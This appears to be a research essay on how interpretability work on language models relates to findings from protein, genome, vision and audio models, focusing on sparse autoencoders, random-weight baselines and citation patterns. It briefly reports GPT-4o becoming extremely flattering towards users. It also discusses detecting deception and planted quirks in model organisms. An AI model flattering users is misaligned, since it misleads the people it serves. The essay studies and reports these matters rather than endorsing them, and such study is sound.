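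By 2023, researchers in the older community were complaining publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". But the newer community had energy, students and millions of dollars in grants, and many language researchers began to call their own work "mechanistic" too.

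Saphra and Wiegreffe find that "mechanistic" now has four meanings. It can refer to research that makes causal claims about a model's internals, to any research on internals, to anything from the safety-linked community, or to interpretability in general. A protein study can meet both technical definitions and still fall outside the third, which depends on who did the research. Simon and Zou's steering of the collagen features, for example, meets both technical definitions because it was a causal test of a model's internals.

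Two participants wrote this history. Both had published in the older community, and they sorted papers partly by the networks and backgrounds of the people who wrote them. Much of their evidence for the clash comes from social-media posts. The history is good evidence that language researchers felt ignored, but weaker evidence of how much work anyone needlessly repeated.

The same criticism came from inside the safety community in early 2023, with superposition as one of the main examples. Other researchers had long studied how concepts mix within a network, which they called "entanglement". In 2016, Arora and colleagues had also described a word's different meanings as being in superposition in its vector. Olah and colleagues said very little about entanglement in *Zoom In*.

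Others replied that research groups often work on one idea under different names, and that having two perspectives can help. They asked for an older paper that had made the same points with similar experiments. I think that is a fair standard for claiming reinvention, and the superposition example doesn't clearly meet it. However, even useful parallel work causes a problem if newcomers who search for one term never find the papers that use the other.

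Researchers can also know a piece of work well and still not cite it. The team that developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, did not cite closely related work by Geiger and colleagues. In one exchange, it emerged that the team knew that work well and considered their own importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

### Counting the references in a survey

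The survey by Barez and colleagues shows how far the two communities that interpret language models have since merged. Its authors include Saphra, as well as Yanai Elazar, who led the experiments that deleted grammatical information from BERT. It cites about 30 works on interpreting language models from 2020 or earlier, including Hewitt and Liang's control task. It cites no work from biology, but a general neglect of work from outside the safety community doesn't explain that absence.

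The table covers the roughly 520 entries from Abahana to Zhou, almost the whole list. Each work is counted under the kind of model it mainly tries to explain. The table doesn't count papers that only introduce a model, or general tools such as methods for comparing two networks or tracing an output back to training data.

| Kind of model explained | Entries |
|---|---|
| Image models, through saliency maps | 7 |
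| Image models, through concepts that people specify | 8 |
| Image models, through neurons, layers or features | 10 |
| Image generators, and models that combine images with text or actions | 5 |
| Sound models | 1 |
| Protein, genome and single-cell models | 0 |
| Medical image models | 0 |

Someone else might put a few of the image papers in different rows or leave some out, so those figures are approximate. The zeros depend much less on the rule.

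Alignment researchers cite much of the image work as history or background. Barez and colleagues credit Olah's group with laying the foundations of the field, but they leave saliency maps and most concept-based models out of their in-depth coverage. Their history of the field cites Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test and several saliency methods to support the point that arguments about attention resemble older ones about saliency. Alignment researchers use some of the papers on models that combine images with text or actions more directly, as evidence that methods such as steering can work beyond text.

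Most of the negative results on image models are missing too. The list omits the ablation study by Morcos and colleagues, the follow-up on selective neurons by Leavitt and Morcos, the work on misleading feature visualisations by Geirhos and colleagues, and both papers on archetypal SAEs.

The survey cites one paper on sound, which labels individual neurons in acoustic models. The paper's first author, Tung-Yu Wu, also co-led the survey, so the citation is weak evidence that other alignment researchers read work on audio.

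### Familiar authors, missing papers

The list includes several researchers who have worked on both alignment and interpretability in biology, audio or vision, but it doesn't cite them for the domain work or image results described in this report.

| Researcher | Work in the list | Work not in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Vig | Attention in language models | Attention in protein models |
| Elana Simon | Circuit tracing in language models | SAEs on a protein model (*InterPLM*) |
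| Anson Lei, Ingmar Posner and Bernhard Schölkopf | Sparse transformers | Interpretability for scientific discovery (*From Observation to Insight*) |
| Thomas Fel and Ekdeep Singh Lubana | Arithmetic in language models | Unstable SAEs on vision models |
| Matthew Leavitt | How language models acquire syntax | Training image models to be less selective |

Given the table, separate social circles are unlikely to explain the gaps. Saphra even co-authored Leavitt's paper on syntax. The survey more likely left out the other papers because they seemed less relevant, or because a search for work on language models didn't turn them up. *From Observation to Insight* may also have appeared too late, as the survey covers methods only up to mid-2026.

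Some biological and medical evidence does reach the survey through general papers. One entry introduced a test of whether a network uses a human concept, and tried it on eye scans as well as ordinary photographs. Another, on models that must reason through concepts chosen by people, used knee X-rays. DeepLIFT's developers tested their method, which attributes a prediction to parts of the input, on handwritten digits and simulated DNA.

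The most relevant case is a 2020 review of shortcut learning by Geirhos and another group of colleagues. One of its examples is a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Barez and colleagues cite the review when they warn that a model can score well on a benchmark without real understanding. The pneumonia example therefore supports a warning about language models, but readers would have to open the review to find it.

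A paper can cite work from another field without showing where it came from. Saphra and Wiegreffe list DeepLIFT among the methods that highlight pixels in computer vision, without mentioning its use on DNA. Barez and colleagues list a well-known early paper on linear probes among studies of linguistic structure, although its experiments were on image classifiers. A count of references therefore understates how much one field draws on another. Readers may also miss evidence from the other field that could help them judge a method.

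### Does the survey's scope explain the gap?

Barez and colleagues say their main focus is on transformers. This doesn't rule out most of the biological work, because ESM-2, Geneformer and scGPT are all transformers. But in practice the survey is mainly about language models. Its section on transfer covers whether methods carry over to other architectures (convolutional networks, recurrent models and diffusion models), but not whether a method that works on text also works on proteins.

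Two studies from other fields would have been useful even within that section. Barez and colleagues write that large-scale studies of features in modern convolutional networks and their variants remain limited. Evo 2 relies mostly on convolutions, so Goodfire's SAE work on it is relevant. Barez and colleagues also write that newer recurrent models raise questions that research on transformers hasn't addressed. The speech comparison by Chrupała and colleagues gives an example from older recurrent networks, where a local probe barely distinguished trained weights from random ones.

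There is a reasonable case for leaving most of the biology out of the survey. It is about whether understanding models makes them safer, and a feature for zinc fingers has no direct bearing on deception. Even with more than 500 references, it also could not cover everything. But the survey does discuss learning new things from models as a reason to study them, and the work cited there is on chess. Protein and genome models would have been at least as good an example.

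The omission matters more for evaluation, where Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging an interpretation: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Their reference list contains no protein, single-cell or medical research, so the framework can't draw directly on tests from those fields. Its links to other fields must come from the image papers or from general methods.

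The five dimensions don't include agreement with evidence from outside the model, which is the first thing a protein researcher would check. This check matters because an explanation can be stable and easy to understand but still be wrong about the world. A language model's intentions can't be checked this way, but some properties of text have an outside record, such as the grammar of a sentence or the location of a city. An explanation of a feature that tracks one of these could be tested in the same way as a feature for binding sites.

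### Citations in the other direction

Researchers in other fields routinely cite work on language models. The protein studies, for example, credit it for SAEs and circuit tracing. Some imbalance is to be expected, because anyone who borrows a method has to cite its source, while a language-model researcher can use an SAE without mentioning proteins. A fairer comparison would consider only whether each side cites the other's findings.

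The imbalance seems to remain even then. Simon and Zou's protein study, Fel and colleagues' vision study and Chrupała and colleagues' speech study all cite earlier findings about text models. These are only three examples, chosen because they bear on tests that matter here. A proper comparison would take a random sample of papers from each side and count how often they cite the other side's findings.

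### What citation studies have measured

No published study appears to have counted how often alignment researchers cite interpretability findings from biology, audio and vision. In the closest study, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues measured how interpretability influences the rest of language research. They started with every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two major language conferences. They then added the works that these papers cite and the works that cite them, which gave a network of 185,384 papers.

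Raw citation counts can mislead because a few famous papers collect most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used a score that gives the chance that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. If three interpretability papers have 2, 10 and 50 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 5 and 20, the interpretability paper has more citations in six of the nine possible pairs, so the score is 67%. It would still be 67% if the most cited paper had 5,000 citations instead of 50. In the real data for 2023, interpretability papers scored 57.1% against machine-translation papers.

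Most citations to interpretability papers came from other parts of language research, but interpretability did not stand out from other topics in this respect. These figures depend on a classifier that predicted each paper's topic from its title and abstract. It did only moderately well across all topics, with an F1 of 0.61. On two further test sets for separating interpretability from the rest, the distinction the researchers cared about most, it was right 78.1% and 87.8% of the time.

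Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of these outsiders, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress in language research would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. The researchers advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, so people who already valued interpretability may have been more likely to respond.

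Their most useful result here came from reading papers as well as counting them. Many new methods built on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers outside the subfield cited such findings without being driven by them. Citation therefore shouldn't be used to measure the higher degrees of uptake. If alignment researchers began to cite protein studies, that alone wouldn't show that they had changed how they test their own claims.

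Mosbach and colleagues explicitly exclude the influence of interpretability on other fields. They also measured influence from interpretability, whereas the question here is about influence on one part of it from biology, medicine and audio.

Their approach could be adapted to alignment research. The database they used labels citations by purpose, such as background, use of a method or comparison of results. The background label corresponds roughly to citation, and the method label to adoption. A researcher could find the alignment papers that cite work such as *InterPLM* and see which labels are most common. Someone would still have to read those papers to learn whether the cited work changed their conclusions.

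Sorting the papers automatically would be difficult because the two fields share so much vocabulary. *InterPLM* studies a "language model" trained on protein sequences rather than text. The survey's reference list also includes *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by researchers at Anthropic, which is about Claude.

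## Which tests and negative results have reached language-model interpretability?

The random baseline has the best-documented route from another field into language-model research. It was first used on image classifiers, and the researchers who first applied it widely to SAEs credited that work. For the other tests covered here, the dates and citations mostly suggest independent discovery or influence from language-model research on the other fields.

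### Random weights in the language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on three kinds of randomised copy. The first had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The second was the same but kept the trained word vectors, and the third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, which left nothing consistent for an SAE to find.

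They then scored 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones where the feature was active. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised weights overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Random weights scored relatively poorly in the smallest models. This fits a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that such scores separated trained from random weights well in a one-layer model.

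Heap and colleagues did find one measure that behaved differently. For each feature, they took the share p of its total activity that fell on each token and calculated the entropy:

H = −(p₁·log p₁ + p₂·log p₂ + …)

With base-2 logarithms, a feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract things. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low. Their features were easy to describe because many responded to just one or a few tokens.

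Simon and Zou had found much the same in their scrambled protein model, where features matched single amino acids but no biological concepts. They could show the difference by counting because they had a list of concepts from Swiss-Prot, whereas Heap and colleagues had to rely on entropy, which they say does not directly measure abstractness.

The protein result came out in November 2024, two months before the first version of the language-model study by Heap and colleagues, which cites no protein work. They cite the randomisation test for saliency maps as the model for their own test, so this is a clear case of adoption from image research. They also discuss Bricken and colleagues, and a study of chess models in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. Given these precedents within language-model research, nobody needed the protein control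 to think of the idea, and there is no visible link to it.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the chess results differed because individual concepts are rare in text but not necessarily on a chessboard. The choice of measure may also matter. Models with random weights did badly when researchers scored their features against something outside the model, such as a chess position or a protein database, but did well when a language model judged the feature descriptions.

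The result got a lot of attention among alignment researchers. In a forum thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, someone asked about the "dead salmon news", a reference to the brain-scanning experiment. Someone replied that several interpretability researchers considered the result valid but thought the scoring procedure partly explained it. The paper's claims have since become more cautious. The first version, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, concluded that features from random and trained models were about equally interpretable. The current title makes a claim only about the metrics.

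### Random parts in the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE to find out how much SAE training contributes. In their headline figures, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.69 on probing with a single feature, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for a fully trained SAE. The 0.87 and 0.69 come from different baselines, though together they make random SAEs look almost as good as trained ones.

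The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The encoder decides when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the feature's direction.

| SAE | Variation explained | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fully random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
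| Encoder fully random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The baseline that does best on reconstruction and editing scores well below the SAE when the probe can use five features. This baseline is also only partly random, because each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point and the encoder trains freely.

The trained encoder matters most for the interpretability score, which depends on when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. The baseline that reached 0.87 had a trained encoder. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SAEs can do without carefully learned directions, but much weaker evidence that they can do without learned activation patterns.

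The causal-editing test measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing the language it gives for the city's inhabitants. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.492 and 0.509. The close match there shows only that none of them could edit facts reliably, so the match at layer 12 is more meaningful.

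Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. They used 3,200 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of all the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction did not guarantee that an SAE had found the true features.

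*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* echoes the title of the saliency study by Adebayo and colleagues but doesn't cite that study. It does cite Heap and colleagues, who cite the saliency study, so the idea may have come through them. It cites no protein control. Its small experiment on CLIP, a model that links images with text, extends the language result to images rather than drawing on image research. The paper justifies its near-random baseline with an observation from training. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variation, against 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved from their random start.

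If random SAEs do well on the standard measures, the measures may be flawed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked this by scoring one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. When two SAEs are each scored once, their scores need to differ by about 0.016 on interpretability, or 0.035 on single-feature probing, to be told apart from noise. This experiment differs in its details from those above, so the thresholds are only a rough guide to the earlier results. They suggest that the trained SAE's lead of 0.03 on interpretability is real and that its lead of 0.03 on probing could be noise.

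Two other standard measures did worse. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features that matter most to a classifier for one category, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for other categories are unaffected. Spurious correlation removal checks whether switching off features can correct a deliberately biased classifier. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as the SAE trained, as though an untrained SAE were better. Chanin advises against using either. The measures also ranked similar SAEs differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs of very different designs.

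### Seed stability

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only around 30% of features appeared in both runs. Later that year, Song and colleagues argued that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a basic requirement and showed that TopK SAEs could reach an average matching score of about 0.80 on a language model.

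The latest study varies the amount of training data instead of the seed. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They matched features between the two SAEs by encoder direction, then separately by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

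| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Tokens | Consistent counterpart | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

SAEs trained on smaller budgets already reconstructed nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore have an SAE that reconstructs well but whose individual features might not persist with more training. A feature and its consistent counterpart may also differ in meaning. In one pair with low similarity, the first feature responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the second to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

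These results also bear on how Fel and colleagues interpret their average matching score for vision models. For the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the average similarity between matched decoder directions was 0.454, but only 2.2% of features met the stricter standard. The average can therefore be near one half even when almost no features have a close match.

The match rates may still be too high. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs, and in two of them the features have the same position in both dictionaries (2,782 and 1,507). With at least 16,384 features in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from unrelated random values, so they probably shared a starting point. As with archetypal SAEs, the shared start may account for some of the agreement, and runs with different seeds could well agree less. Comparing two SAEs trained on 500 million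 tokens with different seeds would show how much agreement is possible.

The near-random baseline suggests one reason for seed instability. If an SAE can reconstruct activations well while its directions stay close to their initial values, then training does little to push two SAEs with different initializations toward the same features.

Language-model researchers have also developed a stability test suited to text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a passage stays active when someone rewords the passage. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features. Suppose k is 3 and the four strongest encoder values are 9, 7, 4.02 and 4.01. A rewording that lowers the third value by 0.02 replaces that feature with the fourth, even though the values have hardly changed.

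In GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, features that were active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs survived a paraphrase 64.5% of the time with k at 32, but only 49.7% of the time with k at 128. Dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing an SAE for its reconstruction would tend to give less dependable rare features. Some of these features may track particular words, in which case they should disappear when the wording changes. A biologist could run a similar test on a genome model, using different DNA sequences that encode the same protein.

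Work in biology and audio could not have had much influence on the early seed results, because the speech study by Aparin and colleagues and the single-cell study by Zhang and colleagues both appeared a year after Paulo and Belrose's paper. In vision, Fel and colleagues acknowledged that language-model researchers had already reported the problem, so that finding reached vision from language-model research.

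Their proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, did reach language-model research. Brzozowski and Chung tested it on a language model as well as a vision model. None of the 35 references in the October 2026 study by Ghosh and colleagues is about archetypal SAEs, proteins or sound. Huang and colleagues cite image work, including *Zoom In*, but as general background on what to treat as a unit of analysis. They credit their stability measure to Tian and colleagues, who also worked on text.

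A missing citation is weaker evidence of a barrier between fields than it might seem, because even a directly relevant warning can take more than five months to reach a close colleague. For example, Ghosh and colleagues relied on both of the measures that Chanin had advised against five months earlier, and they don't cite Chanin's audit, although it concerns the same benchmark and the same language model.

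### Simple baselines

Comparisons with simpler tools did the most to damage confidence in SAEs. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on SAE features and on raw activations for 113 datasets, including some with few examples or unreliable labels, where they expected SAEs to help. SAE probes sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to the methods a researcher could choose from did not consistently improve results.

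AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested two other uses, steering models and detecting concepts. Prompting steered models better than any method that changed their activations. The difference between average activations with and without a concept was among the best methods for detecting it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. A note to *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of comic lyrics about interpretability methods, mentions a later paper that disputes the steering result, with the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" in its title.

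Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025. The team, which included Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, tested SAEs on a practical task where they should be useful, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes on raw activations generalised better than probes on SAE features to kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team cited these results and similar findings elsewhere when it decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, but it kept SAEs as one tool among several.

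Other language-model researchers took up these findings quickly. SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, added a probing test built on the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin found the added test the most reliable measure in the audit. The original SAEBench version used only five datasets. Korznikov and colleagues cite AxBench and the DeepMind results as reasons to doubt that SAEs find meaningful features, and built their baselines partly in response.

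In biology, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues similarly compared deep learning with simple linear models, but their finding was about predictions rather than model internals. Comparing a new method with a simple one is routine in machine learning, and nothing in the language-model work suggests that the practice came from biology.

If anything, biologists could have learned more from language-model researchers here. The enzyme study whose main benchmark lacked a comparison with raw activations appeared a year after these results.

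### Starting from a known concept

Contrastive feature search, which Goodfire used to find Evo 2's features for known concepts, looks like the method language-model researchers are most likely to have overlooked. The Evo 2 paper describes it only in part of one supplementary figure, where few people outside biology would see it. A safety researcher could use it to find features for insecure code without first labeling thousands of other features.

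Language-model researchers were already using almost the same method as Goodfire's contrastive search on Evo 2. SAEBench came out in December 2024, two months before the Evo 2 work. In its original probing test, as Korznikov and colleagues describe it, a researcher picks the features whose average activity differs most between examples with and without a concept. A simple classifier then checks how well those features identify the concept, whereas Goodfire checked its candidates against genome annotations.

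Safety researchers used the general idea of subtracting averages even earlier, in the trigger probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues and the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues, both from 2024. Goodfire's researchers could easily have known these techniques from the company's earlier work on language models.

SAEBench uses the chosen features to score the whole SAE, whereas Goodfire used them to find out what particular features mean. Language-model researchers could do more of what Goodfire did, but they would be extending a method they already have, so the lack of references to Evo 2 isn't a failure to take up a finding from biology.

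### What changed researchers' conclusions about SAEs

DeepMind's team went further in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, partly because of the disappointing SAE results. They now prefer to start from a concrete safety problem, measure progress on a proxy task, and try simple methods first. This is the highest degree of uptake, because a team that had invested heavily in SAEs changed both its view of them and its research plans. The evidence behind the change came mainly from language models, including the team's own experiments.

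A protein researcher might still have seen a use for SAEs after the same evidence, because biologists often want to find something nobody has labelled, and a linear probe can't do that. Nanda's team wanted SAEs to beat other methods at detecting something it could already label. The SAEs' poor result at detecting harmful requests is a good reason to use probes for monitoring, but it doesn't show whether SAEs are useful for discovery.

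Other researchers have gone back to single neurons. The argument for SAEs is weaker if neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that this is true of a transformer's feed-forward layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention heads. It cites the random-transformer study by Heap and colleagues. Arora and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through neurons, and Huang and colleagues cite that work as a warning that SAE features are not the only faithful basis for an explanation.

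In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire goes further, estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if researchers look at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A neuron that is positive for dates and negative for insults would then count as two clean units. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

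The clearest connection between this work and image research is Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*. Cammarata's career is evidence that experience carried over from image research, but not that any particular result from image models prompted the change of view.

Some of the evidence from images suggests the opposite. Raters in the vision-transformer study by Kim and colleagues found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons. Neurons may be easier to interpret in language models than in vision models, or the raters may have struggled with neurons whose positive and negative activations mean different things. Repeating the study with each neuron's positive and negative activations rated separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

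## Should findings from other fields change conclusions about language models?

The studies of neurons and SAE features found opposite results in language models and vision models. Before using a result from one kind of model to judge another, a researcher has to decide how similar the two are, and people in the field disagree about this.

### The case for learning from other models

Kendiukhov argues that biology is the best real testbed for interpretability because it has ground truth that language lacks. Someone who finds a circuit in a model of cells can check it against pathway databases, known regulatory networks and large knockdown experiments. If Kendiukhov is right, safety researchers could learn from biologists which interpretability tools to trust.

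*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such check, which turns a written description of a feature into a short Python script and runs the script against curated annotations. The usual way of scoring descriptions doesn't separate the language model's writing skill from the feature's interpretability. Researchers studying language models could use scripts too, at least for features that supposedly track dates or closing brackets.

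Biological records are incomplete, though. *SAE-RNA* (2025) found features that match known RNA structures such as hairpins, where the molecule folds back on itself, but notes that its interpretations depend strongly on the quality of existing annotations. Where annotations are missing, biologists rely on weaker evidence. In the single-cell atlas, Kendiukhov checked whether unlabelled features tend to be active alongside labelled ones, and found that 95–98.5% of the unlabelled features were in groups that also contained labelled ones. But 6 to 12 groups covered 96–99.5% of all features, so almost any feature would have passed. Kendiukhov acknowledges that this leaves a gap between "not noise" and "biologically meaningful".

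In early 2024, Joseph and Nanda, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, introduced a software library for studying vision transformers. They called such work crucial for safety because advanced AI will handle more than text. A commenter gave two other reasons to study image models. Image generators are far smaller than comparably impressive language models, so there is less to interpret. Some image models also have a known correct output. For example, an image autoencoder should return the picture it received, whereas nobody knows the ideal probability a language model should give each possible next word.

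The same commenter suspected that language seems too easy to understand. Researchers look for circuits that handle indirect objects because grammar already has a term for them. They don't look for "frobnoloids", the commenter's made-up name for patterns that are useful to a model but that people have never named. Images contain a lot of structure that people recognise but can't name, so image researchers face this problem sooner.

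Joseph replied that language might be the special case, because people have already divided the world into words, which makes text unusually easy to interpret. Future AI systems may use sensors for which no human vocabulary exists. To illustrate a limited vocabulary, Joseph gave the example of an image classifier that had 1,000 labels and described children as "abaya", a type of robe.

In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the field's focus on language models a mistake. He wants to know how a network's internals relate to physical things, and thinks it is easier to connect pixels to a real dog than to connect the word "dog" to one. One commenter answered that images are a mess of pixels showing a scene from a single angle, while text maps more naturally onto concepts people understand. Another expected the general laws of network learning to be much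 the same in any realistic domain, so results would mostly transfer. If so, language researchers have no special need to study images, but they also can't dismiss a negative result just because it came from images.

A correct output can come from many different computations, so known outputs don't solve the main problem. Working with images doesn't guarantee useful feedback either. Wentworth and a colleague spent three to four months on an image editor based on their theory of how networks represent the world. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from the failure.

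### The case against

Another commenter on the vision post objected to the word "crucial", arguing that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, though other interpretability work often had. The commenter compared it to fusion power. Many countries will eventually need fusion plants, but the main obstacle now is getting fusion to work at all, so there is no reason yet to worry about building plants outside the United States. The commenter still thought studying varied models was a reasonable bet, and Joseph mostly agreed.

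Eighteen months later, Potts (2025), who is optimistic about the field, still could not point to a safety success story in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering towards users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find the problem.

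Interpretability has made practical progress outside language. For example, steering SAE features reduced Whisper's false detections of speech more than a simpler method did. The fusion comparison also leaves out part of the argument for biology. It assumes that a finished method is being applied to other models, whereas Kendiukhov wants to use those models to test whether an unfinished method works.

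A more serious objection is that safety researchers care most about deception and intent, which no database records. Their closest substitute is a model organism, a language model trained to have a known quirk. One way to test an SAE on such a model is to run prompts unrelated to the quirk, take up to 150 of the most active features, and count how many have labels related to the quirk. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of these models depends strongly on how they were trained. A method that finds a planted quirk may therefore miss one that arose in another way, even in a language model.

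Vision and language models also differ technically. Joseph and Nanda note that most language models process text in one direction, while a typical vision transformer lets every patch of an image draw on every other patch. This can make it unclear which way information flows, and an induction circuit would have to look different. Image patches also have no fixed vocabulary, so a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

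These differences occur within fields as well as between them. ESM-2 processes a whole protein at once, as BERT processes a sentence, while Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA, as a chatbot predicts the next token. Evo 2 is closer than ESM-2 to a chatbot in its task but less similar in its design, because it relies mostly on convolutions.

Model size may matter as much. A commenter replying to Wentworth compared interpretability methods to climbing equipment, which needs testing on large cliffs if it is meant for climbing them, even if nobody reaches the top. Commenters disagreed about whether larger models are easier to interpret. But size can change the result of a test, as it did when Heap and colleagues compared trained and random Pythia models. The ESM-2 model that Simon and Zou studied was far smaller than current language models.

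Image researchers don't have ready-made ground truth for features either. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph (2024) complained that the field lacked a gold standard and that many of its claims were closer to folklore than to findings. One project gave GPT-4o pictures of frogs with the region that activated a neuron marked. GPT-4o's explanations repeatedly named the frogs, although the marked region was the leaves.

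### Did the method fail, or did the model?

If a method finds no sign of gene regulation in a model of cells, the method may have missed knowledge that the model contains, or the model may not contain that knowledge. Both sides tend to treat these two kinds of failure in another field as the same kind of evidence.

If the method missed something the model had learned, one of the method's assumptions was probably wrong, which is a reason to doubt the method wherever it relies on that assumption. If the model never learned about regulation, the result is evidence about that model and its training, but provides little evidence about the method.

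Researchers can't distinguish these cases by checking a biological database, because it describes cells and not what a model has learned about them. Posner and colleagues similarly write that interpretability is about interpreting the model, not the world. Their starkest example is work by Vafa and colleagues, who trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the paths accurately, but probing suggested that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Even this conclusion depends on whether the probing would have found Newton's laws in a model that had learned them.

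To show that a method has failed, a researcher needs independent evidence of what is in the model. One option is to build the structure in, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they wired networks so that feature visualisation showed the wrong picture. Another is to find the structure with a different method, as when researchers used global probes to find learned phoneme information that a local probe had barely distinguished from the effects of random weights.

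When a search for deception finds nothing, safety researchers need to know whether the model isn't deceptive or the method missed the deception. Only tests on structure known to be present can show how often a method misses things. Other fields can provide such tests, which is a better reason to use them than the hope that their models resemble language models in detail.

A shared assumption can also justify a new test before anyone has found a failure. Joseph cites the ablation studies of image neurons by Morcos, Leavitt and others as a reason to suspect that SAE features may be misleading too. In both cases, researchers may assume that a unit with a clear meaning also matters to the model, and they can test this by ablating the unit. The neuron studies aren't direct evidence against SAEs, because neurons and features are different units.

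### Applying the distinction to the main results

The failure to find gene regulation in Geneformer looks more like a failure of the model than of the SAEs, because deep-learning models for cells also did no better than simple linear ones at predicting the effects of perturbations. It should hardly affect confidence in SAEs for language models. This explanation is still uncertain because the studies lacked a positive control.

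The single-cell studies also found failures that count against the methods. Random directions matched known pathways at least as often as trained SAE features did. Attention matched a database of gene regulation largely because some genes have many listed partners. Language model researchers would face the same problem if they labelled features by matching them to topic lists, since long lists and common topics are easier to match. They should check whether random directions match as often, and keep the number of entries per topic the same when they shuffle the list.

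The networks in the random-baseline results were never trained, so we know without consulting a database that they contain no learned concepts. If an interpretability score is as high for random weights as for trained ones, the score is not evidence that the trained model has learned anything. This applies equally to models of proteins, images and text.

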